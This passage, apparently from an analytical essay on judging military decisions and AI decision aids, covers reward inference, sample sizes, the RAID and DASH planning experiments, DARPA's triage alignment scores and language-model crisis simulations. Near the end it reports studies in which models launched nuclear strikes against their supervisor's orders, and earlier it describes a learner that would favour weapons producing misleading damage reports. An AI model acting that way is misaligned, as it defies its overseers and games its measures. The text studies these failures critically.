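where V(r, w) is how good, judged by w, the behaviour under r is in those situations, and β says how careful she is. Bayes' rule then turns the stated reward into a range of probable true values.

Suppose a designer tunes a supply vehicle's reward on roads and fields, where only travel time matters, and the vehicle later comes to a marsh. The reward has no term for marshes, but the training scenarios didn't include any, so the omission isn't evidence that marshes are harmless. Going straight through scores 10 if the marsh is harmless and 2 if it isn't. Going round scores 7 either way. A vehicle that uses maximin over the plausible values chooses the route with the best worst case, so it goes round, and scores 3 points less than it could have if the marsh was harmless.

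The 2017 experiments used small grid worlds where a new type of terrain, lava, appeared only after training. Agents that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered the lava far less often than agents that took the reward literally. However, a battlefield contains many things that were absent in training, and a machine that avoids all of them may never move. An enemy who understood this caution could block a road with a harmless but unfamiliar object.

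Designers can also infer a reward from what skilled people do instead of stating one, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* analyses this ambiguity and gives a general explanation of why combining kinds of data, or behaviour from several tasks, can reduce it.

The two-day war shows why the ambiguity matters. An officer who raids the port on day 1 reveals only an upper limit on what she thinks a surviving aircraft is worth, so her figure could be 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose a new bomb raises the number of enemy aircraft that each airfield attack destroys from 0.6 to 0.8. The airfield attack then gains 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 points if her figure is 0.1, which is still less than the port raid gains, but 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points if it is 0.5, which is more. Two agents that had copied the officer perfectly could therefore do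 opposite things once the bomb arrived. If she chose well, watching her use it once would show which agent had her figure right.

The method also treats observed behaviour as evidence of what people value, when it may only reflect what their superiors measured. A program that learned its reward from the operations of American units in Vietnam might well learn to treat the body count as the purpose of the war, because commanders used it to measure progress.

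## Judging the quality of a decision without a known right answer

Even an accurate measure of results is weak evidence about the quality of a single decision. Suppose one commander picks a plan with a 60 per cent chance of success, and another in the same position picks a plan with a 50 per cent chance. Only the first succeeds in 30 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.5), and only the second succeeds in 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5). In the remaining half, both succeed or both fail. If a headquarters promoted whichever commander had the better result, it would promote the worse planner in 20 per cent of cases and have no basis for choosing in half.

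The better decision is the one with the higher expected utility, given what the commander knew and valued when she made it. The outcome also depends on luck and on facts she could not have known. Lawyers also separate a decision from its outcome when they ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from an attack.

### Why war supplies too few repetitions

Repeating the two plans would eventually show which is better, but slowly. After 20 attempts with each, the 50 per cent plan will have done at least as well as the other about a third of the time. Analysts commonly want a test that detects a real difference 80 per cent of the time and reports a false one only 5 per cent of the time. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed with each plan is roughly

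n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing between plans with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 takes about 385 attempts with each plan. Larger differences need far fewer. The fighter pilot's close attack succeeds with probability 0.80 and her long-range attack with probability 0.50, so about 36 attempts with each would be enough to tell them apart.

An anti-aircraft crew may fire hundreds of times in similar conditions, but no fleet fights 385 similar battles. The enemy will have changed its tactics long before then, so the later battles would not test the plans under the same conditions.

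Pooling records from different kinds of battle can mislead, because commanders choose their plans to suit the situation. Suppose night attacks succeed against 80 per cent of weak positions and 40 per cent of strong ones, while day attacks succeed against 70 per cent of weak positions and 30 per cent of strong ones. Night attacks are better in both cases. But if four in five night attacks are against strong positions and four in five day attacks are against weak ones, the pooled success rate will be 48 per cent for night attacks and 62 per cent for day attacks.

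Nobody sees the result of the plan that the commander rejected. Kenney searched north for the convoy in March 1943. The payoff matrix lists one day of bombing if he had searched south, but that figure is calculated, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions about weather and repositioning used to produce it.

A staff can learn more from the same battles by checking its forecasts. If it gave a 60 per cent chance of success to 200 quite different operations, about 120 should have succeeded. This tests the probabilities, the third of the four steps DeWees and colleagues describe, but not the values in the fourth. A staff could also pass by giving every operation the average success rate, which would not help it choose between them.

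### Errors in the damage report

All these calculations assume that someone knows which attacks succeeded. US forces end each targeting cycle with a combat assessment. One part, battle damage assessment, estimates the physical damage to a target and how well it can still function. Another part examines how well the weapons performed, and analysts use both to recommend whether to attack again. Physical and functional damage can differ. A radar with a wrecked antenna may be working again the next day if a spare is fitted, and an undamaged radar may not be working because its power line is down.

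Suppose assessors recognise 90 per cent of the targets that an attack destroyed, but also report 20 per cent of the surviving targets as destroyed. The 60 per cent plan appears to succeed 62 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the 50 per cent plan 55 per cent. The difference between the plans shrinks from ten points to seven, and the number of attempts needed with each plan to tell them apart doubles to about 770.

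More attempts cannot correct an assessment error that differs between the plans. If the 50 per cent plan uses bombs that throw up a lot of smoke and debris, assessors might report 40 per cent of its surviving targets as destroyed. Its apparent success rate would then rise to 65 per cent, above that of the better plan. A program that learned from those reports would come to select weapons whose near misses produce the most smoke and debris.

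### Fighting the same battle twice

A wargame can approximate what would have happened under the other choice. In 2005 DARPA tested RAID, a program that predicted enemy moves in city fighting and recommended friendly ones. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments in which a commander fought each simulated battle twice, with the same mission and starting positions, once advised by RAID and once by four human experts. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied so that practice did not always favour the same adviser. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents without knowing which adviser the commander had.

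The score combined progress towards the objective, enemies killed, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. The experimenters adjusted the weights for each type of mission and had military experts review them, so the score depends on someone's values, as any weighted sum does. But it measured the results of carrying out a plan against a live opponent.

Commanders with RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID made no difference, they would do at least that well by chance about 24 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, which had nine of the pairs, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent, short of the usual 95. If the standard deviation they report, 10 points, is the spread of the differences within pairs, an experiment would need nearly 80 pairs to detect a true gap of 3.2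 points reliably. At two hours a game, that is more than 300 hours of play.

The evidence was firmer for predictions of enemy positions, which the experimenters could check against where the enemy teams actually went. RAID and the human staff both predicted positions up to 30 minutes ahead, and the staff's average error was twice RAID's. However, both sides could see all of each other's positions in these games, which no real commander can count on.

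### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force had plans from people and machines judged on their soundness as part of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and the Air Force build software for one part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, describes how the first sprint compared crews' performance with and without new software. Crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the software, so that they couldn't reuse remembered answers. But because the run without software came first, some of the improvement could have come from practice. RAID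 guarded against this by varying the order.

The DASH 2 experiment, in July 2025, tested software that recommends the best available weapon for a target. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley reports that the software was as accurate as the human crews. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

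Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more guarded. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. Claude wanted a person to check the plans. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten, she would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans.

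Counting options is also a weak measure because three hundred solutions to one problem may be small variations on a few ideas, and a commander will carry out only one. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the software also ranked its recommendations. The share of problems in which the top-ranked plan was sound would be more useful to a hurried battle manager than the number of plans or the share of all plans that were valid.

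DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, such as an airstrike with its supporting aircraft or the protection of a disabled ship. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied software, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley gives these results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | Time to produce courses of action | Judged viable and tactically valid |
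|---|---|---|
| Human crews, typical | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | under one minute | 97% (best machine) |

### What the 97 per cent measures

The Air Force evaluated the plans from its experiment itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* adds that the squadron that hosts the sprints analyses the results and passes them to the project's leaders. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the judges or gives the criteria for "viable and tactically valid". They also don't report how many plans the judges examined or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

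A much smaller study is easier to assess because it supplies such details. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated 15 answers from language models on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). On a question about the weaknesses of one formation, every pilot gave every model a 3. The researchers concluded that the reference text supplied to all the models was probably at fault. Three pilots are too few to rank the models with confidence, but readers can see this and give the ratings less weight.

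Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap in DASH 3. Even a difference between 29 sound plans out of 30 and 12 out of 25 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But that calculation treats each plan as a separate test. If a machine wrote 100 plans for five problems and reused the same sound approach within each problem, the judges would in effect have tested it on five cases.

The comparison also sets the best machine against typical human performance. If seven tools each produced sound plans 70 per cent of the time and judges examined 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 81 per cent on average through luck. An 11-point advantage from luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but a fair comparison would be between the average tool and the average crew, or the best tool and the best crew, and Henley does not give the figures for either.

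Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the crews were working outside their normal training, under deliberate time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a trained crew plans an ordinary airstrike correctly.

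People and software both received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the best software did not. But the company that scored 97 per cent had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. An air force could do the same before a war with data it already holds, though it would have less time for a new enemy missile that appeared in the first week.

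Whether a plan counts as viable also depends on what the scenario includes. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. According to DefenseScoop, the software gave wrong answers in some earlier runs because the Air Force had supplied no weather data.

A viable plan can still lose, because the enemy may shoot down aircraft that have enough fuel and the right weapons. The fighter pilot's close and long-range attacks would both pass a viability test, although the close attack is much more likely to destroy the missile system. The accounts of DASH 3 include no results from carrying out the plans against an opponent. A viability test doesn't require hundreds of battles and can rule out the infrared weapon under cloud, but it cannot rank the remaining plans.

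DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a later experiment, in May 2026, that chained together software for identifying possible targets, matching weapons to them and generating courses of action. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund described faster decisions as an initial trend while the analysis was still under way. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

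### Agreement with a trusted medic

The DASH judges could at least call a plan invalid when its weapon would not work. In other decisions, competent people disagree about the right choice. A medic with more casualties than she can treat has to decide whom to help first, and another medic might choose differently with the same information. DARPA (2022) announced the In the Moment programme for decisions of this kind. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that ordinary AI evaluations rely on people agreeing about the correct answers, which then serve as the standard.

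DARPA's In the Moment programme measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a person whom others trust. Researchers identify attributes that distinguish one decision-maker from another, such as willingness to take risks. They then measure a person on these attributes, adjust the algorithm to match, and calculate an alignment score between the two. DARPA chose Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms and CACI to evaluate them, so the developers do not evaluate their own work (DARPA, 2023).

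The evaluation also measures whether people would delegate decisions. In I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, Turek describes a test in which triage professionals see the responses of an aligned algorithm, an unadjusted algorithm and a human, without knowing which is which, and then say which one they would delegate to.

For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), researchers wrote triage scenarios with several possible answers, each reflecting an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or the belief that some patients deserve care more than others. They instructed a language model to show a high or low level of an attribute and counted how often it chose the matching answer.

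Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's software matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase of In the Moment and earned higher trust ratings than unadjusted models. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* lists among the results of CACI's evaluation that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, held trials with military medics in October 2025 to explore whether people are more willing to delegate to a person or system that shares their priorities.

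There is a good case for measuring agreement. A medic who leaves some casualties to a machine needs to know whether it will do what she would have done, and the alignment score measures this directly. The score also makes her responsible for the priorities, roughly as DeWees and colleagues want commanders to be responsible for their written values.

But a high score does not make the decisions good. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes with a high and a low target for each. One of the twelve targets is low fairness, so a model would get a perfect score on it by treating patients unfairly. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is hurt more seriously than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model treats the thief first. When asked for a high regard for moral desert, the model treats the other person first because of his "moral merit". If both were wounded soldiers, the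 First Geneva Convention would forbid that choice, since it allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

Trust in a machine is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions, since people may trust it because it shares their mistakes. If a group of medics all underestimate internal bleeding, they will prefer to delegate to an algorithm that also underestimates it, and patients will die at the same rate as before. Where patient survival can settle a question, it is better evidence than the medics' preference.

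Disagreement between experts also limits the scores. If they split 60 to 40 on a case, no algorithm can agree with a randomly chosen expert more than 60 per cent of the time. An algorithm that chose each answer as often as the experts do would agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It would score lower than one that always sided with the majority, although it represents the range of expert opinion better. Even a single expert's choices may be inconsistent. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that choices between pairs of patients are unlikely to fit a single overall order of preference. An expert's choices between three patients could form a cycle, like the three fleet plans, and a machine could not use them to decide whom to treat first.

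The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity and to delegation without a person supervising each decision. Evaluators will then have to rely more on agreement as evidence, because nobody will be there to notice when a particular choice is wrong.

### Crises without a winning score

Researchers have also had language models play governments in simulated crises. These games usually have no winning score, so the researchers grade how far each model escalates. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. In each round a model chooses an action, and its escalation rate is the share of rounds in which it chooses military posturing, economic pressure, escalatory rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance.

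Each of those rounds adds the same amount to the rate, so a harsh speech counts as much as leaving the alliance. Suppose that over ten rounds, one model makes harsh speeches in four, and another withdraws from the alliance once and otherwise negotiates. Their rates are 40 and 10 per cent. If an analyst instead gave 1 point for a harsh speech and 10 for withdrawal, the first model would score 4 and the second 10. Choosing those points takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the relative values of fighters and carriers in a table.

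All eight recent models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek, escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The increase under coercion was too consistent to be chance (p < 10⁻³⁰⁰), although the p-value is that small partly because there were many simulated rounds. An escalation rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and the two should be reported together.

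*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studies simulated nuclear crises and records the highest escalation level in each game, on a scale that reaches 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 in two games played under a deadline. It had chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other, and in each case a random accident built into the simulation raised the level to 1,000. Scoring by outcome would rate the two games the same, but the model's decisions differed by 225 points, and only the decisions are evidence of what it would do next time.

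Other experiments have found much less escalation. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated only once in more than 700 valid decisions across the three English-language scenarios. When the prompt described the situation in terms of losses, they tended to match instead of negotiating. The labels may explain part of the difference between the studies, since another scale could count matching a rival's threat as escalation. A model may also avoid an option labelled "escalate" but reach a similar level of escalation through a series of smaller steps.

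A strategy with a lower escalation score can produce a worse result. A government that surrendered the disputed territory on the first day would have an escalation rate of zero, while one that persuaded its opponent to settle by moving troops once would have a higher rate but might have protected its interests better. *AI Arms and Influence* found that when models de-escalated, they reduced their aggression without making concessions. This may have been needlessly rigid or sound bargaining, depending on each side's goals and how it would have responded to a concession, neither of which the escalation scale measures.

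Some actions are failures on almost any view of the aims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, in which models launched nuclear strikes that violated their supervisor's commands. An evaluator can count such cases by comparing the action with the order, without a scale. Estimating their rate again takes many repetitions, because they can be rare. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which the same paper describes, violent and nuclear actions were rare outliers, though most of the five models produced some. If a model launches no forbidden strike in 300 simulated crises, its true rate of such strikes could still plausibly be as high as one in a hundred.
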